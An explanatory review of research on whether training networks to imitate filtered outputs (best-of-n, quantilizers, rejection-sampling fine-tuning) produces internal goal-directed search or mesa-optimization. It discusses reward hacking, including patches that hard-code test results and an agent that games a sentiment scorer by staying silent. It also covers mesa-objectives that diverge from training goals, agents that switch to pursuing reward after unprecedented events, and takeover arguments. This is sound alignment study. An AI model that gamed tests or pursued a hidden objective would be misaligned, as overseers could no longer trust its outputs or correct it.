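# Whether imitating filtered outputs teaches a network internal goal-directed search

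## Selecting outputs and training a network to reproduce them

A language model produces text by sampling, so the same prompt yields a different output on each attempt, some better than others. Developers draw many outputs from a model, score them, keep the good ones and train a network to reproduce them. The trained network tends to do better on a single attempt than the original model did. Developers apply this method to programming, mathematics, summarization and agents that act in physical or simulated environments.

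The procedure as a whole performs a search, in which the model generates candidates and a scoring rule picks among them. This search runs outside the network, in a few lines of ordinary code. After training, that code is no longer used, and the network answers in a single attempt. Researchers disagree about what the network has learned in place of the search. It may have learned to map prompts directly to the kind of outputs the scoring rule selected. It may also have formed an internal measure of whatever the rule rewarded, and it may even generate options internally and use that measure to choose among them.

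### The procedure

A model that repairs software bugs might write eight patches for each bug report. This model is the *base policy* (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions). A *filter* keeps the patches that meet a *selection criterion*, here passing the project's tests, and drops the rest. The remaining patches follow a new probability distribution, the *selected distribution*. Developers then fine-tune a network on these patches, which means they continue its training on this smaller dataset until it gives such patches high probability. The fine-tuned network is the *distilled policy*.

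Filters differ in how they select, and three forms recur in the literature.

**Best-of-n** draws n independent outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. Write F(y) for the score quantile of an output y, the chance that a fresh output from the base policy scores no higher than y. For y to win, it has to turn up in one of the n draws and the other n−1 draws have to score below it. With continuous scores, where ties do not occur, this gives

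selected(y) = base(y) × n × F(y)^(n−1).

Text is discrete, so the same output can be sampled more than once. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact formula for this case, which replaces the factor n with a correction term between 1 and n. The choice of n also affects quality. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a larger n can amplify errors in the score, because the selected output is increasingly likely to be one that the score overrates.

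A **quantilizer** picks at random from the top fraction q of the base policy's outputs, ranked by score:

selected(y) = base(y) × 1/q inside the top fraction, and 0 outside it.

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) argues that a system that maximizes an imperfect score may do so in strange and harmful ways, and that a system that chooses at random among fairly good, fairly ordinary actions is less likely to. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, proposes building a quantilizer from a generative model by sampling repeatedly and returning the top output. Strictly, this is best-of-n, whose output distribution differs in shape from a quantilizer's.

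**Rejection-sampling fine-tuning** replaces the ranking with a check that an output either passes or fails. If the base policy passes with probability p on some prompt, then

selected(y) = base(y) × 1/p for outputs that pass, and 0 for the others.

This is a quantilizer whose q is the pass rate, so selection is more severe on harder prompts. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) took eight samples for each of 6,000 prompts and kept at most the first that passed, which left 1,912 examples. As a side effect, the training data lost every prompt on which all eight samples failed.

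Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training language-model agents. Its scale varies widely. In *Marathoner* (2026), a large model attempted 53,000 tasks, and a much smaller model with nine billion parameters was trained on 40,820 runs that had passed every unit test. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), the developers drew four candidates per query from their own model, kept about a million examples after filtering, and retrained from an earlier, clean checkpoint.

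When the selected outputs come from a stronger model, an ability that a network gains by training on them may not come from the selection at all. Slinko and colleagues used a dataset of about 25,000 runs by a stronger model, 39 percent of which had passed their tests. Their smaller model solved 7.0 percent of the problems in a software benchmark before training, 28.5 percent after training on an equal mix of passing and failing runs, and 30.9 percent after training on passing runs alone. Most of the gain therefore came from copying a more capable model, and filtering added 2.4 percentage points.

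### How far selection moves the distribution

Each formula multiplies the base probability by a factor. The table gives that factor for best-of-16 and for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, when scores are continuous.

| Score quantile of the output | Factor, best-of-16 | Factor, quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 13.8 | 10 |
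| 1.00 | 16 | 10 |

Best-of-16 almost never selects a median output. It makes outputs above roughly the 83rd percentile more likely than a single draw would, and this increase grows all the way to the top. The quantilizer cuts off sharply at the 90th percentile and samples from the outputs above it without favouring the higher-scoring ones. About one time in five, none of the 16 draws lands in the top tenth, so the best-of-16 winner comes from below the quantilizer's cutoff.

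Selection multiplies an output's base probability by a factor of at most n for best-of-n and 1/q for the quantilizer, which limits the expected harm. Let c(y) be any nonnegative measure of harm, for example 1 if a patch deletes a user's files and 0 otherwise. The expected harm after selection is the sum of base(y) × factor(y) × c(y) over all outputs, so it is at most the largest factor times the base policy's expected harm. If one base output in 10,000 deletes files, the rate after selection is at most 16 in 10,000 with best-of-16 and 10 in 10,000 with the quantilizer at q = 0.1. The rate is highest when the file-deleting patches also have the highest scores.

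The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is or can measure it. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even if no one has inspected any of them. MIRI reports that Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal among strategies that respect such a limit on harm.

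The bound scales with the base policy's expected harm, though, so it offers little if the base policy is already dangerous. It also covers only one choice at a time. If damage requires a particular combination of two independent choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make that combination 100 times as likely. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where quantilizers do badly. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, nobody sets a limit in advance on how much likelier an output can become. If the base policy passes on a prompt once in a thousand attempts, filtering makes each passing output 1,000 times as likely.

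The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the average shift instead of the largest one. It is the average logarithm of the factors of outputs drawn from the selected distribution. Every output of a quantilizer has the factor 1/q, so the divergence is log 1/q, or 2.30 for q = 0.1 (with natural logarithms). For best-of-n it is log n − (n−1)/n, or 1.84 for n = 16. Best-of-16 therefore stays closer to the base policy on average than this quantilizer does, although its largest factor is higher.

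Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The divergence for this model cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when every output is so improbable that repeats among the n draws are rare. Long texts usually meet this condition, but yes-or-no answers do not.

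### From selection to imitation

Best-of-n can run on each prompt without any training, but it must generate n outputs for every answer. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the main obstacle to using best-of-n in place of fine-tuning. Several groups have trained a policy to match the best-of-n distribution with a single sample, so that selection is needed only during training. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) gives the need to generate n outputs as the reason for this work.

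Sessa and colleagues set out what such training optimizes. They look for a policy that minimizes a divergence from the best-of-n distribution, and the choice of divergence decides what kind of training results. The *forward* divergence averages over best-of-n winners:

average over y from best-of-n of [log selected(y) − log policy(y)].

The network's parameters affect only the second term, so lowering the divergence means raising the log-probability that the network gives to the selected outputs. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. In practice, one draws n outputs, keeps the best, adds it to the dataset and trains as one would on human-written text. The score only determines which outputs enter the dataset. The network receives no scores and is not trained on rejected outputs.

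Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has the same structure. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that training only on positively rewarded samples minimizes the cross-entropy between the network and the base distribution reweighted by reward. Cross-entropy is the standard loss for next-word prediction.

The full BOND method supplements imitation with the *backward* divergence, which averages over the network's own outputs. Sessa and colleagues prove that the gradient of this divergence equals that of a reinforcement-learning update with a reward based on each output's score quantile. In their summarization experiments, the forward divergence alone raised score quantiles less than a mixture of the two. The mixed version trains the network directly on information about scores, including those of outputs that score badly. Findings about networks trained with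 the full method, or with reinforcement learning in general, therefore do not necessarily apply to networks trained only to imitate selected outputs.

Developers can also repeat the procedure. Applying best-of-n to a perfect copy of a best-of-n policy is equivalent to applying best-of-n² to the original, so four rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-16. The cap on harm grows at the same rate. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a single round produces a policy that is at best as good as best-of-n applied to the base policy.

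In practice, networks trained on filtered outputs reproduce them imperfectly. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on best-of-n samples to make it write positive film reviews. The fine-tuned model did not balance high scores and closeness to the base policy well, while best-of-n itself did better than every trained alternative. *FASTER* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports that a policy trained to copy the best of several sampled actions did substantially worse than the paper's own method of filtering candidates. The paper attributes this to the scoring function changing during training, which meant that the actions the policy had to copy kept changing too. A fixed filter doesn't have this problem, so the film-review result is more relevant here.

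### What would count as search inside the network

Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". *Internal search* here means computation inside the network that generates or compares candidates and chooses among them by such an objective. A trained model that does this is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the objective it uses is its *mesa-objective*. The prefix, from the Greek for "below", distinguishes the model from the training process, which is itself an optimizer that searches over network parameters.

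On this definition, good results don't prove that a system searches. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which its designer optimized to keep water in a bottle. It does this very reliably without optimizing anything itself. Similarly, a distilled policy could write excellent patches without searching, because the filter and the training process did all the searching beforehand.

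Direct and amortized optimization differ in when the optimizing happens. *Direct optimization* solves each problem from scratch by evaluating options against an objective. *Amortized optimization* learns a mapping from problems to good solutions during training, so each later answer takes little computation. Best-of-n distillation is designed as amortized optimization, and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues from this distinction that such training does not produce a searcher. However, the design of the training does not by itself determine which algorithm the network ends up running, and the claim that a network "has learned the goal" can mean several things. Discussions often conflate three questions.

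A patch-writing network may represent the selection criterion internally, by tracking whether the patch will pass its tests or how likely a half-written patch is to pass. That likelihood is relevant to exact token-by-token imitation. Researchers look for such representations with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the information could be a by-product of earlier training on code and have no influence on what the network writes.

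To test whether the network uses that representation to choose its output, researchers have to change the internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Even a positive result could come from a simple mechanism. For example, activity that indicates the current line is likely to introduce a bug might lower the probability of continuing that line. The criterion would then guide the output even though the network had evaluated only one patch.

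To compare candidates, a network must represent two or more alternatives, evaluate each, and produce an output that depends on which one scores better. By definition, a network performs internal search if and only if it makes this comparison and represents an objective internally. That objective can differ from the filter's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for red things instead of doors, and no test in those mazes would reveal the difference.

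### Why the answer matters for safety

The theorem that bounds harm applies to the selected distribution. It covers a distilled policy only as far as that policy reproduces the distribution, and a low training loss is weaker evidence of this than it seems. Suppose a distilled policy matches the selected distribution 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produces one particular destructive output, which the base policy would produce once in a billion attempts. The forward divergence is about 0.001, which is easy to overlook, but the destructive output is now a million times as likely as under the base policy, far above the cap of 10 or 16.

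Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained quantilizers this way, by imitating the top-scoring human demonstrations, and warned that the theoretical guarantee covers the exact distribution, while the trained copy may do worse. Carey tested them on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. In all three, the score used for ranking deliberately differed from the real goal. The trained quantilizers beat agents that maximized the score in every task. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, one strict quantilizer did clearly better in a task with a hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee held only for pinball.

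The network was not trained on filtered outputs for new inputs, so its behaviour on them depends on the algorithm it learned. A network that learned a direct mapping may produce something mediocre, or close to what the base policy would have written, when a problem is unlike those in its training data. A network that searches could still find outputs that score well by its internal objective, including ones the base policy would almost never produce. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective under such a shift, whether or not that objective still agrees with the one used in training. In the maze with blue doors, for example, the agent would walk competently to the nearest red object.

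## The view that selection teaches no search

A distilled policy can fit its training data without comparing candidates, and several researchers conclude that it probably won't learn to compare them. Some base this on what supervised learning computes and how little room a network has to search, and others on what the network imitates. Two narrower claims are that a network can pursue a goal without searching, and that it learned to search before anyone filtered its outputs.

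### Optimization that ends before the network runs

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) starts from what each kind of optimizer minimizes. In notation that a reader of the essay suggested, x is a problem, y is a solution, and L is a loss, which is lower for better solutions.

direct: answer(x) = the y with the lowest L(y)

amortized: answer(x) = f(x), where f is the network with the lowest average loss on a dataset of problems and their solutions

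Amortized optimization minimizes an objective over networks instead of solutions. In best-of-n distillation, the filter finishes comparing solutions and picks the winner before the network is trained to imitate it.

Millidge argues that, with unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized optimizer would make the best possible prediction of what solution the dataset would contain. For a network trained on best-of-16 winners, extra computation brings its outputs closer to the best-of-16 distribution but not beyond it. Millidge's own example is a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100 with the solution to AI alignment. Today's internet contains only speculation about what such a textbook might say, so a more accurate model would imitate that speculation more accurately. Similarly, if the base policy never fixes a certain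 kind of bug, the selected distribution contains no fixes for it, and a perfect imitator would produce none.

Millidge concludes from this that if the data contain nothing harmful, better modelling should make an amortized optimizer safer, and the main risk is that it generalizes wrongly. A commenter objected that the harmful solutions a direct optimizer would find can also get into the dataset, and the imitator will then learn them. This objection is especially strong for filtered data, because a filter that runs a project's tests also keeps patches that hard-code the expected results. Removing these patches may be as hard as constraining a direct optimizer.

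Millidge adds an argument about the network itself to the one about the training target. Language models compute each token (a word or piece of a word) in a *forward pass*, one trip through a fixed number of layers. Tree search, as programmers write it, loops many times, keeps several branches open and returns to earlier ones. Millidge thought a powerful search would be hard to implement in a network without loops or branching, though larger networks or new designs might change this.

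Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, adds that search takes a lot of computation. Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that training favours compact algorithms, and that "search for whatever scores well" is a compact way to specify complicated behaviour. Vendrov replies that a short program can be very slow. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is about as short as a sorting program can be. Training a network fixes the amount of computation in advance and adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answer within that limit. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. Every candidate that the network evaluates uses some of this computation, which it could have used to make a better first guess.

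Vendrov allows an exception for problems with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where there may be no shortcut that beats searching. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, an online instalment of the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, accepts part of the argument. It says developers who spend far more computation on training a model than on running it should generally expect a network of finely tuned heuristics. Its counterexamples are chess, shogi and Go, where the best systems its authors knew of combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

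One of those systems, AlphaZero, comes close to filtered imitation. Its policy network learns to reproduce the move choices of a tree search. In the discussion of the essay, Vendrov expected that this network did not search when used alone, but admitted being more confused about it than about other game-playing systems. Because the network is trained to copy a search's results, it might make the same mistakes as a search in unfamiliar positions. A distilled policy could likewise repeat the filter's mistakes without containing anything like the filter.

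Millidge also concedes that, for some problems, the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem. Training would then still fit a mapping from problems to solutions, but the mapping would contain a direct optimizer. As a possible early example, Millidge notes that language models can fit a straight line to data points in their prompt, perhaps by running an iterative procedure across their layers. This concession considerably weakens the first half of the argument, so the case against search rests on the architecture and the computation that search requires.

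Commenters on Millidge's essay also disputed the architectural argument. One replied that the idea that search needs loops comes from a particular family of computer programs, and that nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires. A network without loops can compute a very large range of functions. The same commenter thought that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they must be doing something close to search. Another disagreed, arguing that a large enough collection of heuristics would produce the same behaviour.

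A fixed number of layers limits how many steps a search can take in one forward pass, but it doesn't prevent a network from weighing a handful of options in parallel. A language model also has a loop, because it runs one forward pass per token and reads its earlier tokens each time. Millidge describes step-by-step written reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If a filter keeps the whole text, the network learns to write out attempts, reject some of them and try others. Part of the search then takes place in the text, where anyone can read it, but the architectural argument covers only the computation between one token and the next.

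### Copying an optimizer and having a goal

People plan and solve problems, so a system that imitates them will appear to do the same. In an online exchange in 2022, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, distinguished two kinds of system that imitate people. The first predicts what a person would write next, and it optimizes because that person happens to be working toward something. The second has an objective of its own and imitates people because doing so serves that objective.

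Christiano placed the language models of the time in the first group because it was much easier to get useful work from them by having them imitate a person solving a hard problem than by devising a text whose continuation they could predict only by solving the problem. A system optimizing for accurate prediction would presumably use its full ability on the second task too. Christiano treated this as weak evidence. If stronger models continued to fit the pattern, he would expect any change to come later than he had thought. He also thought that systems probably do both to some degree, and doubted that argument alone could settle the question.

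Some systems in the first group may still search. A network could reproduce a programmer's patch by running a search like the programmer's, and another participant in the exchange remarked that a system imitating an optimizer is still an optimizer. The two groups differ in their objectives. A network that copies people takes its objective from whoever it is currently copying, so the objective changes with the prompt. A network of the second kind would pursue a single objective in everything it writes. For a distilled policy, that objective might be to match the selected distribution or to satisfy the selection criterion. Christiano's observation gives little guidance about this case, because it concerned models that had learned mostly from unfiltered text. Developers have since trained models extensively on tasks with checkable answers.

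In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner asks whether the score used in training would become the trained system's goal. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Thoughts about the button played no part in putting the trash away, so the training doesn't strengthen them.

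Turner rejects the argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents with high reward. By the same reasoning, humans should want genetic fitness because evolution selected for it, but they mostly want other things. Selecting for a high score selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies a high score. A filter that keeps patches that pass their tests favours an aim such as "fix the reported bug" as much as "pass the tests", provided that both lead to the same patches.

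Turner wrote about reinforcement learning in which the score determines the size and direction of each update. A network that only imitates filtered outputs never receives the score, so it has even less opportunity to learn to pursue it. The argument is weaker when training starts from a pretrained language model, which Turner noted in 2022 makes a difference in ways the essay had not analysed. Turner has since given up one supporting argument, that a system could hardly begin to seek reward early in training because it would not yet know what reward is. Language models have already been trained on text about rewards, graders and unit tests. A patch-writing model can therefore represent the selection criterion from the start, and fine-tuning could strengthen whatever use the model makes of that criterion.

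Turner allows that trained agents may have goals and plans. The trash-collecting robot, for example, may plan intelligently to get trash into the can. If Turner is right, a distilled policy is unlikely to search for high scores themselves, but it could search for something that accompanied high scores during selection.

### How far closeness to humans helps

Michael Cohen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter of Google DeepMind argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an imitator can be safe whatever goes on inside it. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor and easily recognized imitation of a human, whereas training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable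 from humans. They conclude that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from imitation should have to defend every step of their account. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six opposing arguments, several of which involve a subroutine that hijacks the imitator.

This argument depends mainly on its first half, the claim that an imitator that acts as people do would not acquire such power. The second half is weaker, because nobody has observed what people do once they have that much power.

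Filtering changes the target of imitation. Suppose the base policy imitates humans perfectly and the filter is best-of-16. If selected and unselected outputs are mixed in equal numbers, an observer who can score them and guesses "selected" for every output above the 83rd percentile of unselected outputs will be right about 89 percent of the time. Even fairly mild selection thus produces outputs that are easy to tell from ordinary human ones. However, a weaker form of the argument still holds. Every selected output is one that a human might have produced, and none is more than 16 times as likely as before. A perfect imitator gives zero probability to anything humans would never do, and selection cannot raise that probability.

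Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible, which they consider dangerous. Filtered imitation falls between the two, and repeated selection moves it toward those agents. Five rounds of best-of-16, each sampling from a perfect imitator of the previous round's selected outputs, raise the cap from 16 to about a million. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that anyone could build a dataset of only optimally planned human actions, because people cannot recognize such actions. Filters do not remove this obstacle, since a test suite can show that a patch passes but not that it is optimal. But filters make it easy to build a dataset of only successes, which gives a network less evidence about how people fail.

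Real base policies imitate humans imperfectly, and Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this imperfection can matter a lot. They study a common safeguard in reinforcement learning, in which developers penalize a new policy for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, a learned predictor of people. Developers hope that a policy close to the predictor will also be close to the people.

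Small divergences do not add up the way short distances do, so a policy can be close to a model of a programmer without being close to the programmer. Suppose a careful programmer never deletes a user's files, and a model that predicts this programmer gives deletion a probability of one in 1,000. The divergence of the programmer from the model is about 0.001. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the programmer is infinite, because the policy sometimes deletes files and the programmer never does.

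The main theorem in Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until an event that has never happened before, then predicts actions that pursue high reward. If the switch adds k bits to the program, the counterpart starts with at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the original. Both predict the past equally well, so past data does not change this ratio. A reinforcement-learning agent that waits for the event and then switches to pursuing reward therefore adds a total divergence of at most about k bits, however long it continues afterwards.

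The number k is small when the reward and the event are both simple to describe, and it does not depend on how trustworthy the people were. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that this reduction is extremely slow. They compare it to driving, where unprecedented road conditions still occur after developers have collected enormous datasets.

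They also tested part of the reasoning on a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and received reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. The unmodified model served as both the student and the base policy. The agent's total divergence from the base policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (a nat is the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5.

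Most of the divergence came from the first few silences. Once the conversation had gone quiet, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time. The behavior of a policy within 10 nats could be at most about as rare as one conversation in 22,000, and according to the paper, real teachers probably fall silent less often than that.

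The experiment selected much more strongly than filtered training usually does. By the formula log n − (n−1)/n, a single round of best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach a divergence of 10 nats. Four rounds of best-of-16 would also reach it if each round's imitation were perfect, since they equal best-of-65,536. The theorem is also limited, because no real network is the idealized predictor it describes and because the experiment did not test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple to describe.

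Neither result shows that filtering produces search. The theorem assumes that the agent pursues reward. A filter applied only to outputs from before the unprecedented event can neither favour the hypothesis with the switch nor rule it out, because both hypotheses produce the same outputs up to that point. The result does weaken the reassurance that a cap of n seemed to offer, because the cap is relative to the learned base policy, which may give some probability to things no human would do.

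Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator as a remedy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and the remaining probability is the chance that it asks a human for help. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than the human demonstrator would. Best-of-n applied to this imitator would then be at most n times as likely as the human to take any given action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves such guarantees and shows that the requests for help quickly become rare. Nobody knows a practical way to build this imitator.

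### Pursuing a goal without comparing options

A network can steer toward a result without comparing candidates. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski separates processes that try out many options and keep the best from processes that act once and respond to what happens. A thermostat belongs to the second group, and a guided missile probably does too. The missile may keep a simple model of where its target is and calculate a course from a formula. Such a missile represents an objective and works out how to reach it, but it never evaluates a second course, so it is not an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

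Demski later applied the same idea to trained networks and called the resulting systems *mesa-controllers*. A patch-writing network of this kind might detect a missing check and add it, then adapt to an unusual variable name in an earlier line, producing a working patch through a series of learned reactions. A penalty on computation might discourage internal search, but it would have little effect on such a network, which does no computation-heavy search.

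Learned reactions can also become more general. Demski imagines a network that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the network can learn that rule. If the patterns change over time, it must infer the current pattern from recent days, and its predictions improve as it sees more days even though its parameters no longer change. With enough variety, a general procedure for learning patterns may be easier to acquire than all the separate patterns. Demski could not say whether the language model GPT-3 had learned such a procedure or only recognized which familiar pattern it was in.

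Researchers disagree about how much safer such a system would be. Vendrov suspects that at the same level of ability, search is more brittle and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations. *asot consequentialist models as a superset of mesaoptimizers* denies a sharp boundary between executing heuristics and reasoning. It predicts that a large enough collection of heuristics could produce plans powerful enough to be dangerous. If so, showing that a distilled policy does not search would answer only part of the safety question.

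Some of the disagreement is also about what "search" means. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who debated the point with Vendrov, uses it for any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. Trying out candidates is one inefficient way to search in this sense. People working on a hard problem spend most of their time on subproblems and analogies, which Wentworth counts as search but Vendrov does not, because they evaluate a few dozen possibilities at most. A distilled policy could therefore be a capable general problem-solver, and a searcher in Wentworth's sense, without performing internal search as Hubinger and colleagues define it.

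### Search that pretraining already taught

On another view, a distilled policy may search, but the filter did not teach it to. A model sees proofs, chess games, debugging sessions and arguments in pretraining, and may learn some form of search to predict them. Filtering then makes successful outputs, and whatever internal processes produce them, more frequent.

The formulas for selection support this view, since each one multiplies the base policy's probabilities by a factor. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive a similar result for reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty. With the strength of the penalty absorbed into the score r, the best possible policy is

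target(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Maximizing reward under the penalty is equivalent to minimizing the backward divergence from this target. An output that is impossible under the base policy is also impossible under the target.

Filtering can make a network use a method much more often without teaching it anything new, as an invented example shows. Suppose a base policy has two ways to write a patch. In 5 percent of attempts it considers several fixes internally, and 60 percent of those patches pass. In the other 95 percent it writes the first fix that fits, and 10 percent of those pass. So 12.5 percent of its patches pass, and 24 percent of the passing patches come from the careful method. If a network copies the passing patches along with the methods behind them, it uses the careful method 24 percent of the time after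 one round of filtering and copying, 65 percent after two and 92 percent after three, when its pass rate reaches 56 percent. Someone who looked inside only the final network would find search in nearly every attempt and might conclude that the filter created it.

The example depends on the network copying the method along with the output, but the training data contain only the patches. A patch produced by careful comparison may look the same as one produced by a lucky guess. The network might learn to produce careful-looking patches directly, without comparing alternatives, in which case filtering would reduce search. The reweighting formulas do not show which outcome occurs, because they describe only the probabilities of outputs, not how the network computes them.

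They also apply to each prompt separately, and only to a perfect copy. Fine-tuning changes parameters that the network uses on every prompt, including prompts for which nobody selected outputs. A language model also gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so almost any behaviour is formally "already there". The position is therefore informative only as a claim about mechanisms. If it is right, any search machinery in a distilled policy should also be present in its base policy, though perhaps used less strongly or less often.

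## The view that a good imitator recovers the selecting process

Best-of-16 is a search, and the outputs it selects reflect that search. Some researchers argue that the simplest way for a network to predict these outputs is to run something like the process that produced them. If they are right, imitation can create internal search that the base policy lacked, and this learned search may not have the limits of best-of-16.

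### From a planner's outputs to a planner

The AI researcher David Krueger made this argument in a short essay, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019). Suppose a flexible model with a reasonable preference for simple explanations learns to imitate human decisions. People make decisions partly by planning, so a good imitator should learn a good approximation of human planning. The approximation probably won't be exact, though, and the error may be in how the model plans. Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or who puts a ceiling on how much any outcome can matter. The model might infer a planner without the limit or the ceiling, which could be dangerous.

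The argument covers any data whose source, like humans, is well described as planning over a long horizon. In the discussion below *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger said the core of the argument was an intuition that a preference for simple explanations favours something like a planning process over something like a lookup table. Krueger also warned that, although supervised learning only rewards good performance on the current example, a system trained this way may still act as if it were trying to influence the world, depending on the task.

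Best-of-n compares finished outputs and does not plan, so the argument fits it only loosely. Its number of draws is, however, a limit comparable to a planning horizon. A network that learned "write the highest-scoring patch" instead of "write the best of 16" would lose that limit on how far selection can move the distribution. But the training data are strong evidence against the first rule, because half of all best-of-16 winners fall below the 96th percentile of the base policy's outputs, and a system that always found the maximum would never write them.

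Krueger listed several reasons why the problem might be less serious. The person being imitated may have had information that the imitator lacks, in which case the learned solution may look very different. Mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless. Developers could also choose a family of models that rules out planning-like solutions. Krueger was very uncertain about how much the issue matters. The point about missing information also applies to filters. A filter runs each patch against the project's tests, while the network may see only the bug report. In that case, the network can only estimate what the filter would accept and cannot recover the filter itself.

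One commenter replied that a badly wrong planner would be easy to spot. If the human in the data never takes over the laboratory by force, even a modest classifier could distinguish that human from an imitator that did. Krueger did not expect developers in the coming decades to have imitators that could pass such a test. In another exchange, a reader argued that the data would quickly rule out any hypothesis of dangerously powerful planning, because such a planner would already have done something drastic. Krueger called this a very good argument but suggested that networks may learn general ideas first and exceptions later. A network might discover planning before it learns how short-sighted and restricted human planning is, and it would be dangerous until it did.

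The reader's argument has another gap. Data can only rule out hypotheses that have already made wrong predictions, but the theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns hypotheses that match all past behaviour and diverge only after an unprecedented event.

There is also experimental evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the process behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) examines a model that predicts the paths of planets very accurately. The researchers tested what it had learned by giving it a small amount of new information and observing how it extrapolated. The model's predictions of the forces on the planets implied a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity, which fits on one line and should have been easy for a learner that prefers simple explanations. A single result from physics doesn't show that networks never recover the process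 behind their data, but it makes accurate imitation weak evidence that they have.

### When search is worth learning

Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce a searcher at all, and they describe the trade-off with a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of problem, and each needs a completely different strategy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. (Picking the best of 16 outputs supplies four bits.) The network can also supply x bits of its own on each problem it meets, but training has to spend f(x) bits to build that ability. The rest of the training is spread over the N kinds of problem, so each receives a total of

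(P − f(x)) / N + x.

An extra bit of search by the network is therefore worthwhile as long as it takes fewer than N extra bits of training. If it takes 1,000 bits, search is worthwhile when there are more than 1,000 kinds of problem. With fewer, the training is better used on heuristics. The network's limited computation also caps x.

This view seems more plausible when a filter applies one fixed score to many prompts, because the right patch changes with every bug report while the rule for accepting patches stays the same. Hubinger and colleagues also expect search to have an advantage as a form of compression. A general method for finding paths has a shorter description than a list of every turn in a long maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze solver even when the data contain only one maze. Similarly, "write a patch that passes" is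 much shorter than a list of good patches for 50,000 bugs.

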